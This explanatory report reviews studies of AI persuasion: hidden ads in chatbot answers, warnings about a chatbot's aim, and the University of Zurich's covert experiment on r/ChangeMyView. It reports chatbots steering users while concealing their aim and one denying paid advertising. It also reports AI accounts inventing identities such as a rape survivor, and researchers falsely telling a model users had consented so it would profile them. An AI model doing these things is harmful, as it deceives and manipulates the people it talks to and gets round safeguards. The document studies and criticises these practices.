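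A third of participants used a chatbot without ads. For the rest, software inferred the user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product and had the model work it into the reply. Half of this second group also saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad.

Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer realized that these were ads. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned the training sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. That is a reasonable guess, since chatbots without ads also name well-known brands.

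Tang and colleagues say in their introduction that 49% of people didn't notice any ads even with a label. Their detailed results suggest that this figure counts people who missed the label, as 29 said they had. The label was a small link in the corner, and someone could miss it but still recognize a sales pitch, so the share who missed the ads may have been different. Only four people clicked the link. About 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, and one of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

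People who used GPT-4o with hidden ads rated it more credible and helpful than people who used GPT-4o without ads did, probably because the ads came with links, which some participants took for references. One participant said that the chatbot seemed to draw on credible sources. The ratings suggest that a hidden ad can make an answer look better researched, but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

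The researchers also tested whether ads made the model perform worse. With instructions to advertise, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 64.6% to 62.2% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and from 30.8% to 28.2% on coding. Its scores on four other tests barely changed. When GPT-4o graded GPT-4o-mini's conversations, the version with ads did worse in every category.

Participants never used GPT-4o-mini, so these results don't show that they preferred measurably worse answers. But ads did spoil some of the answers they got. In one cover letter for a teaching job, the chatbot claimed that the applicant made classroom materials with Canva, a design tool, apparently to make room for the ad.

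Most criticism of the ads came only after the survey started asking about products and advertising. The same participants who had earlier given high ratings then called ads in chatbots manipulative and intrusive.

### How ChatGPT shows ads

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US for adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that ads are always labeled, visually separate from the answer and unable to influence it. According to the company's help pages, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. Each ad appears below a response with the advertiser's name and logo. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if the user has ad personalization turned on, to signals from their wider use of ChatGPT.

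The format of ChatGPT ads is still changing. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that ads at first didn't appear after a user generated an image, but OpenAI now says it is testing a visual ad format during image generation. By late June, according to SEO-DAY's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), the label had changed from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the ad box to the right.

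Microsoft had put ads in its Bing chatbot by 2024 (Tang and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic has marketed its chatbot as ad-free, in a commercial that University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026) describes: "Ads are coming to A.I. But not to Claude."

If OpenAI's account is accurate, ChatGPT's ads are quite unlike those in either experiment, where the advertising changed the answer itself. Users can see from the label that the box below the answer is an ad, but they have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the answer is independent of advertising.

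Labeling ads also doesn't address a shop's preference for its own products. A retailer could instruct its shopping assistant to favor its most profitable products, much as the researchers' chatbots favored sponsored books. There might be no ad to label, because no outside advertiser would have paid.

### From books to politics

An effect of 34 percentage points almost certainly wouldn't carry over to a choice between political parties. Five books that fit the same request are close substitutes, and few shoppers will have had strong feelings about which to take, unlike someone who has voted for one party for twenty years. Salvi and colleagues tested only ebooks, so the effect may not even carry over to a car or a pension. Amieur, Roussillon and Goga write in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that the effectiveness of AI persuasion in real-world settings is largely underexplored.

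The experiment also gave the chatbot unusual control over the decision, because the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere and clicking on a book ended the session. By contrast, a voter hears from other people after leaving the conversation and may not vote for weeks.

The closest political equivalent may be a voter waiting in line who asks a chatbot about five candidates for the local school board. The voter knows little about the candidates, may have no party label to go by and will decide in a few minutes. I expect a slanted chatbot to matter far more there than in a presidential election.

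Persuasion may be easier to notice in politics, at least for people who follow it. When Fisher and colleagues gave people slanted political chatbots, 54% called them biased, more than twice the share of shoppers who noticed the bookselling chatbot's persuasion. Politics may not explain the gap, because the questions differed and the political chatbots were instructed to play "radical" partisans. But someone who knows the case for a policy can tell when a chatbot leaves it out, while someone who doesn't is as badly placed as a shopper reading a one-line description of an unfamiliar book.

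The method of these experiments would transfer to political persuasion more easily than their results would. Researchers could give people a choice of five little-known candidates, have the chatbot favor one chosen at random, and ask afterwards which one it favored. A guess would still be right only 20% of the time, and participants would have no party loyalty that could be confused with the chatbot's bias.

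## Experiments that warn people in advance

Experiments that warn a random half of participants in advance can show whether hiding a chatbot's aim adds to its influence. Fisher and colleagues couldn't establish this by asking people afterwards. If the warned half shifts less, not knowing the aim must have added to the chatbot's influence on the others.

In recent experiments it usually did. Warnings about a chatbot's aim or bias cut persuasion by between about a quarter and a half.

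### Why a warning might help

In *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977), Petty and Cacioppo found that people who knew a message opposing their view was coming started thinking of counterarguments before it arrived. Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) describes a broader process, in which people learn over the years how persuasion works and reinterpret what someone is telling them once they recognize an attempt to persuade them. For example, they may take a compliment on their taste differently once they realize the person giving it is trying to sell them a sofa.

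*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the older experiments and found, across 17 comparisons, that people who got a warning were 0.42 SD less persuaded than people who received the same message without one. The benefit seems to depend on people thinking about the issue. In a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, a warning cut persuasion by 1.32 SD among people with an immediate stake in the issue, but by only 0.17 SD among the rest. In three experiments, researchers distracted some groups between the warning and the message, and the warning gave those groups no detectable protection.

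Warnings can also briefly increase agreement with the position people are warned about. In 20 comparisons that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had moved an average of 0.43 SD toward the position they were about to hear. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that agreeing early spares people from feeling gullible. This shift doesn't seem to last once the message arrives, so warnings are better tested by measuring opinions after the conversation.

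### A warning that AI can be told to persuade

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning on Americans who were about to discuss politics with a chatbot. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. It didn't disclose that this chatbot had such instructions.

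In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four opinion questions with a choice between two charities, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points.

In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others saw a specific warning, which added that the AI "was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with the statement under discussion. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The general warning's effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference between the two warnings was far from significant.

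Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48%, or 46% for the general warning alone. Those percentages are rougher than they look. Measured in points, the pooled reduction was only 2.06, while people without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42:

2.06 ÷ 8.42 ≈ 24%.

The two averages weight the studies differently, so 24% isn't a better estimate, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the method of averaging. The percentages may also understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed. People who give strong answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and no warning could prevent that. Because the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, this softening probably accounts for some of the 8.42 points.

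Naming the direction may have added so little because people could see it for themselves once a warning had made them suspicious. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage, for example, can tell when a chatbot is arguing against it. A specific warning might add more when the direction is hard to see, as it was for shoppers choosing between five unfamiliar ebooks.

The experiments don't show whether the warning also lowered trust in balanced answers, because every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade and nobody received a balanced answer. Orchinik and Rand did ask about trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100, well within what chance could produce.

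### A warning that the chatbot favors the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to measuring that drawback, because their chatbot was meant to correct mistakes. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to be as persuasive as possible while remaining truthful, and had three rounds to talk each person out of one such belief.

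Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a notice that no AI is perfectly neutral, though developers try to reduce bias. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, which meant left for Republicans and right for Democrats.

Half of those who got the party warning also read about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's reelection effort and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

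Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the short party warning (23% less) and by 0.86 with the longer one (28% less). The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the longer one. The even-handed notice made no detectable difference, and the estimate was precise enough to make it unlikely that the notice reduced persuasion by more than about a sixth.

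DiGiuseppe and Robison used another language model to compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant argued more. People who read the longer warning wrote more and pushed back more but weren't more dismissive, so they seem to have treated the conversation as a debate instead of ignoring it. A partisan warning may bring back some of the arguing that Tomaino's participants skipped when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

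In this case, the arguing helped people keep mistaken beliefs. The warning suggested a partisan motive and didn't reveal the chatbot's real instructions, which were to move people toward the economists' consensus. As a result, people discounted truthful arguments. Their general trust in chatbots also fell slightly, by 0.10 SD.

The claims about Altman were all true, but the researchers chose them to make him look like a Democrat to Republicans and a Trump supporter to Democrats, so the warning was itself selective persuasion. Politicians could use the same method to protect a false claim from correction, and DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that Trump already calls AI "woke".

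### Why naming the aim does more than naming the machine

Gallegos and colleagues found that labeling a message as AI-written made little difference to how persuasive it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compares a label with a warning about the chatbot's aim in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier chatbots had shifted opinions on them fairly easily. The chatbot was told to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

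One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the label, the chatbot's aim, the position it would argue for and its instructions word for word, including the instruction not to reveal its aim.

| Notice | Average shift toward the policy (points) | Voiced disagreement in the chat | Felt deceived (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% | 1.78 |
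| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 1.74 |
| AI label and aim | 6.3 | 15.5% | 2.02 |

Adding the aim to the label reduced persuasion by 6.8 points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 9.3.

The label told people almost nothing new, since 98% of those who saw no notice also said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the label also made little difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where many readers wouldn't otherwise have known that an AI wrote the message. A better explanation is that knowing the source doesn't tell people whether an argument is one-sided, since both AIs and people can give a fair summary or a sales pitch. Knowing the chatbot's aim gives people a reason to ask what it has left out.

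The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. The even-handed notice said that AI is imperfect but mentioned no particular motive to look for, and it had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't name a direction either, but it said that a chatbot might be trying to persuade.

Warning people about a persuader's method may also protect them less than warning them about its aim. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to a chatbot that openly argued against their opinions. In some conversations, it also received their heart rate and pupil size from a virtual reality headset. Halfway through, the researchers told participants about these sensors. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved toward its position about as much as before. The study was very small, and the disclosure always came before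 the last two conversations, so fatigue or familiarity could explain the lower ratings.

Warnings made no detectable difference to persuasion in *Just the Facts*, the experiment on conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. A chatbot's explanation of how aircraft leave trails of ice crystals, for example, is just as easy to check when readers know it is meant to persuade them. The economic claims in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were also partly factual, but they were harder to check and closer to party politics.

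### How much of the effect comes from hiding the aim

The UK experiment suggests that hiding the aim can roughly double a chatbot's influence, but that figure should be treated with caution. The notice revealed both the chatbot's aim and its instruction to conceal that aim, and participants may have resisted because they resented the concealment. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist, and adjusted their answers.

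However, the aim wasn't fully hidden from the other two groups, because the researchers had told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Even without a notice, people leaned toward agreeing that the chatbot had tried to influence them. A warning might make more difference with a chatbot that passes for a neutral adviser.

Warned people may overcorrect and reject good arguments, as some of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants probably did, so we also can't conclude that half of the persuasion was illegitimate.

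The UK experiment also supports the argument that a hidden aim prevents complaints. People who learned the chatbot's aim rated it as more manipulative than people who saw only the label did. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. The chatbot had identical instructions in both groups and moved opinions about twice as far in the label-only group, but people in that group had less reason to object because they didn't know the instructions.

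### Who could give the warning

Researchers can write an accurate, specific warning because they wrote the chatbot's instructions. In everyday use, usually only the operator knows the chatbot's aim, and an operator who wants to hide it has no incentive to give an honest warning.

The law could require disclosure. EU rules on political advertising already make advertisers identify political ads and name their sponsors, though they don't cover chatbots. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* suggests extending this approach to persuasive AI, with binding disclosures that outsiders can audit. Disclosure could work when a campaign writes its aim into a system prompt, but it would do little about a bias that a model picked up in training, because the company may not know about it.

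A general warning doesn't require anyone to know the aim, so a company could show it to every user. But most of those users may be talking to honest chatbots. Let *s* be the share of conversations in which the chatbot is steering the user, *b* the benefit of a warning in one of those conversations, and *c* the harm it does in an honest one by making the user discount accurate information. Warning everyone does more good than harm if

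*s* × *b* > (1 − *s*) × *c*.

If the harm equals the benefit, more than half of all conversations would have to involve steering. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, the threshold falls to about 9%.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments don't measure *c*. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that it can be large for a partisan warning. Out of 1,000 people with a mistaken belief, about 344 gave it up when they saw no warning, and about 221 did after the longer warning. Their even-handed notice had little or no such effect, but a notice that mild may also fail to protect people from a steered chatbot. Users may also stop paying attention to a warning that appears above every conversation.

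A general warning makes more sense on a chatbot run by a political campaign or a shop, where some steering is likely, than on an assistant that people mostly use for homework and recipes.

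## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

People may read and respond differently when they know they are being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them, the forum's moderators or Reddit. The researchers posted AI-written arguments from accounts that posed as ordinary users.

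Users repeatedly and publicly credited the accounts with changing their minds. The researchers calculated that the accounts persuaded people three to six times as often as human commenters did, but that ratio is much less certain than it sounds.

### A forum for changing minds

On r/ChangeMyView, which had about 3.8 million members at the time, a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge or question some part of the post.

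Posters give a comment a delta for changing their view, but the change can be fairly small. The researchers reproduce a real discussion in which a poster proposed paying teachers more if their subject is hard to staff, and awarded two deltas. When awarding the first, the poster thanked a commenter for raising factors they had ignored. When awarding the second, the poster agreed that all teachers should earn enough. The poster didn't say in either reply that they had given up the proposal.

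The forum's rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-written content. The moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, called the forum "a decidedly human space". They said they would have refused if the researchers had asked to run the experiment there.

### How the accounts wrote their comments

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web to screen out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models writing the replies might not know about. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.

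For a generic reply, the researchers gave the models only the post's title and text. For a personalized reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. For a community-style reply, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

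The system wrote sixteen drafts for each post. Generic and personalized drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A language model then judged the drafts in a knockout tournament. The winning draft was posted after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than 10. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt from the study's planning documents that forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

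In the prompt for guessing posters' traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers presumably included this so that the model wouldn't refuse to profile strangers.

### What the researchers counted

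The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in the period the abstract covers. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The table shows how often a comment won a delta.

| Kind of comment | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic AI reply | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalized AI reply | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-style AI reply | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
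| Human comment | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalization made no detectable difference. If the three AI groups were equal in size, each had about 159 posts, and the true gap could be anything from about 7 percentage points in favor of the generic replies to about 10 in favor of the personalized ones. So the experiment doesn't show that profiling people made the AI more persuasive, although some press coverage called the personalized replies the most effective.

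The community-style replies did about half as well as the others, although the researchers had trained their model on successful comments. The reason isn't clear. These replies all came from one modified model, while the others came from a mix of three, and the training may have taught the model how people on the forum write without improving its arguments. The gap between community-style and generic replies is barely larger than chance would easily explain.

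The press reported different totals. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes an archive of 1,532 AI comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release.

These figures cover different things. The abstract counts posts rather than comments, and it leaves out anything the accounts wrote after the researchers finished the abstract. The archive covers 1,515 discussions on five forums, so at least a few of its comments come from outside r/ChangeMyView. It still has 251 fewer comments than the press total, perhaps because some had disappeared before the moderators compiled it.

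### Whether the AI was three to six times as persuasive

The researchers got their headline ratio by dividing each AI rate by the human rate, which gives 3.3 for the community-style replies (9.0 ÷ 2.7) and 6.7 for the personalized ones (18.0 ÷ 2.7).

The comparison with humans wasn't randomized. The researchers randomly assigned the type of AI reply each post received, but people chose which posts to answer, when to answer and how much effort to make. Some human comments arrive hours after the poster has stopped reading, while the AI usually replied within minutes. The researchers say their results held when they accounted for timing, but the abstract doesn't give the figures.

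The human average also includes hasty comments, whereas a model had picked each AI comment as the best of sixteen drafts. To address this, the researchers compared the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized replies won deltas at a higher rate than about 99% of these users and about 98% of the experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. This is better evidence than the comparison with the average, though experts also choose which posts to answer.

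The missing posts are a bigger problem. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%. A poster who loses interest may be more likely to delete a post and less likely to award a delta, so leaving out deleted posts could make any commenter look more persuasive. With equal groups, the AI replies earned about

159 × (0.168 + 0.180 + 0.090) ≈ 70 deltas.

That is 14.6% of the 478 posts the researchers kept. If every dropped post counts as a failure, it is

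70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%.

The press totals give a similar figure, since 137 deltas from 1,783 comments is 7.7%.

The human rate would need the same treatment, and the abstract doesn't explain how it handled deleted posts. If the 2.7% already includes human comments on deleted posts, the fair comparison is with 6.6%, and the AI did about 2.4 times as well. If the human rate leaves those comments out, it would fall too. Should it fall by the same proportion as the AI rate, the AI did about 5.4 times as well. (Both calculations pool the three kinds of AI reply.)

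The researchers' method of counting successes may favor humans. They counted a human comment as successful if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the thread below it, even for an argument that someone else added later.

It is also uncertain which of the other users were human. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison assumes other commenters weren't using AI to improve their arguments. If AI did help them, the human rate is too high and the AI's real advantage is larger. Some of the posters who awarded deltas to the AI may also have been bots. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* criticizes the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts.

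Willison raises a different objection, that the AI could invent whatever life story suited the argument, while an honest human can draw only on their own experiences. The experiment may therefore show that making up relevant experiences helps win arguments, whether a human or an AI does it. Humans on Reddit also make things up, but probably less consistently than a system explicitly permitted to do so.

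Even a fair comparison of delta rates wouldn't show how many people changed their minds only because of the AI. If the AI wins a delta with a point that a person would have made an hour later, the AI gets the credit, but the poster would have ended up with the same opinion anyway. To measure the AI's effect, researchers would have to leave a random selection of posts without an AI reply and compare how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone.

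These comments were still probably more persuasive than typical human comments on r/ChangeMyView, though how much more is unknown. The AI is well ahead even in the cautious calculation, and Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the result fits laboratory findings that AI is more persuasive than most people.

### What the posters didn't know

The posters who awarded deltas knew that their views had changed but did not know that an AI had written the comments, so the experiment is evidence about persuasion by a hidden source.

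The experiment provides much less evidence about hidden aims. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so the posters knew the comment would argue against their view and had asked for that. They didn't know that a model had picked the comment from sixteen drafts, or that researchers were counting the deltas they awarded.

The experiment couldn't detect changes of opinion that people didn't notice in themselves. They would have had no reason to award a delta, so the researchers would have recorded a failure. The researchers also didn't measure the effect on people who read the discussions without posting, who may well have outnumbered the posters.

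The researchers say in the abstract that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written their accounts' comments. This is weaker evidence that the accounts passed as human than it seems. In their notice about the experiment, the moderators reassured readers who might wonder how to discuss fake AI accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that the rule normally discouraged such accusations. Someone who suspected a bot might have kept quiet or told the moderators privately, and the researchers would not have known in either case.

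Reddit itself caught many of the accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed counted 34 accounts, and the moderators listed 13 that were still active when they published their notice, so Reddit had already removed about 21. The researchers' message to the moderators included a list of accounts that Reddit had removed for breaking its terms of service. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

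Reddit's systems may have flagged the accounts for reasons unrelated to their prose, such as their posting patterns, so readers may well have been unable to tell that an AI wrote the comments. Anyone repeating the operation on a larger scale would still need to avoid being flagged, because removed accounts can't be used to persuade people, even if their comments sound human.

### The people the AI pretended to be

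One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Another claimed to be a trauma counselor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Decoder, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. An account arguing about immigration described a Hispanic wife, her parents' journey from El Salvador and how her relatives voted.

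Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common this was by having a language model, Llama 3.3, label each of the 1,532 comments in the released archive.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claims an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Cites an outside authority, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Disagrees with or corrects the other person | 93.3% |
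| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |

The first figure amounts to 657 comments. If it is accurate, the inventions were a routine part of how the system argued, rather than a few cases that the researchers missed in their review.

The labels for identity claims seem fairly reliable. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 50 comments that the model had labeled as having identity content and 50 that it hadn't, and found no systematic errors. Some of the other labels seem to have been applied more loosely. The model labeled 46.1% of comments as targeting the other person's identity, but in one printed example, about relations between the US and Europe, the "targets" were American tourists, Europeans and Americans, and the comment says nothing about who the poster is. Two comments labeled as appeals to experience contain no personal experience in the part the paper prints.

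Jaidka and Ahmed looked for eight thinking errors that the comments displayed or encouraged, such as judging how common something is from one vivid case. The model found that error in 43.8% of comments. Two people checked 400 of the model's labels and agreed with about 95% of them, but the researchers had used the same sample to improve the model's instructions, so it was probably less accurate on the rest. The paper's summary lists confirmation bias first among the especially common errors, although its table puts it in 24.4% of comments, behind four others.

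Compared with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, the AI comments used far more authority claims and more disagreement. Some of this difference may come from the comparison itself. The forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the post, so a high rate of disagreement is expected. The typical AI comment was 226 words long, and longer comments have more room for a citation or an anecdote. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions.

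The analysis can't show which tactics worked. The archive doesn't record which comments were generic, personalized or community-style, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't relate the tactics to the deltas. Someone could compare how often comments with and without an invented identity received deltas, but the result would be hard to interpret. The model may have posed as a survivor or a counselor mainly when the subject was personal, and people may be more or less open to changing their minds about such subjects regardless of who the commenter claims to be.

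### How the experiment became public

The university's ethics committee expressed doubts before the study began, calling it "exceptionally challenging", a spokesperson told 404 Media. Its non-binding advice was that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

The moderators also say that the ethics committee had considered a plan to use arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and community-style arguments without consulting the committee again.

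On March 17, 2025, after they had finished posting, the researchers contacted the moderators. They admitted breaking the rule against AI comments and apologized, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, asking it to apologize publicly, review how the study had been approved, and advise against publication.

The university replied that it had investigated and issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. It said it had no legal power to block publication. It argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks to users were minimal.

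The moderators told the forum about the experiment on April 26. They listed the accounts that were still active and left the comments up so that people could see what they had been replying to. Two days later, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that Reddit was contacting the university and the researchers with formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts.

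The university then told reporters that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. It promised to investigate further, adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Reddit said it had refined its automated detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The researchers removed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* links to a copy.

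The university has refused to name the researchers. One of them told Giovanni Spitale, a critic of the experiment who also works at the university, that they were receiving dozens of death threats. Jaidka and Ahmed still cited the study as anonymous in 2026. Neither the result of the university's further investigation nor any lawsuit by Reddit appears to have become public.

### Whether the deception was justified

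The researchers argued that they had to keep people unaware. Someone running a propaganda campaign won't label their bots, so a test with labeled bots wouldn't show how people respond to such a campaign. They also argued that r/ChangeMyView was a gentler place for a test than most because its users ask for arguments against their own views. They said they had reviewed every comment and that none advocated harmful positions.

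The first of these arguments has some merit. Disclosure might not have changed how persuasive the bots' arguments were, since labeling a message as AI-written made little difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. But it could easily have changed whether posters replied or awarded a delta. A disclosed bot can still be used to study other questions. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, a study partly funded by the University of Zurich, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when they disclosed that it was AI, though that is a different outcome from changing someone's mind.

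The moderators thought the experiment was unnecessary and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving any users. That method is much less intrusive, but it can't show whether a real person would award a delta to a new comment. The experiment's results are hard to interpret, but the moderators went too far in claiming that it "demonstrates nothing new".

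The defense based on users' willingness to hear counterarguments is weaker. Someone who invites disagreement on a post about sexual violence hasn't agreed to argue with a machine posing as a survivor. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, proposes judging a field experiment by whether the actions it involves are ethical. Inventing a rape victim to win an argument seems to fail that test.

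The claim that no comment took a harmful position also looks doubtful. The Decoder reports that one of the accounts argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

Several internet researchers objected to the lack of consent. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology told The Atlantic that the experiment was the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. She and others worried that the uproar would make it harder for researchers using ordinary methods to study AI's influence.

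Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado compared the Reddit experiment with one in 2012, in which Facebook changed which posts users saw for a week to find out whether it affected what they posted. She said the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal". The Zurich accounts studied individuals and talked to them under false names.

The experiment may also have harmed people who never received an AI reply. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The university's assessment covered risks such as trauma to individuals. A loss of trust across a forum of nearly four million people is harder to measure, and reviewers who consider one participant at a time are likely to miss it.

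The moderators cooperate with researchers who ask first, and gave Retraction Watch a list of studies the forum had joined. They would have refused this one, so asking permission would have meant running it elsewhere or recruiting people willing to take part without knowing every detail in advance, and either would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic.

If a study's importance is supposed to justify deceiving people, it matters how much the study could have found out. The researchers could have left a random half of the posts without an AI reply. This would have shown whether adding their comments changed more minds than other users' replies alone, and it would have halved the number of people they deceived.

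## An eight-week field trial and the case that real-world effects are small

Posters on r/ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue with them, which most people never do. According to the minimal-effects view, persuasion by AI or anyone else changes few minds under real conditions. An eight-week trial from November 2026 provides the most direct support for this view. A chatbot secretly argued with its users about an economic policy and barely changed their opinions.

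Anyone who holds this view has to explain why chatbots do so well when researchers pay people to talk to them.

### What happens when people sit down to talk

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports the largest set of experiments. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the average effect at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message it had written.

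The models did best when told to supply facts and evidence, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Given that instruction to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Not all were true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased the shift in opinion by less than a point.

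A study in *Nature* the same year tested whether chatbots could change people's candidate preferences. In the US, more than 2,000 participants wrote explanations of their preferences, which the researchers gave to a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes of conversation, Trump supporters had moved almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters had moved more than two points toward Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points.

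David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of both papers, said that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and about one in 25 US participants, changed how they would vote if the election were held that day. He added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (Free Malaysia Today, *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

Newer models have also outperformed expert human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They could choose their issues, research them in advance, practice for hours and earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI was still reliably more persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli,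 2026) puts its lead over the debaters and canvassers at about 5 points.

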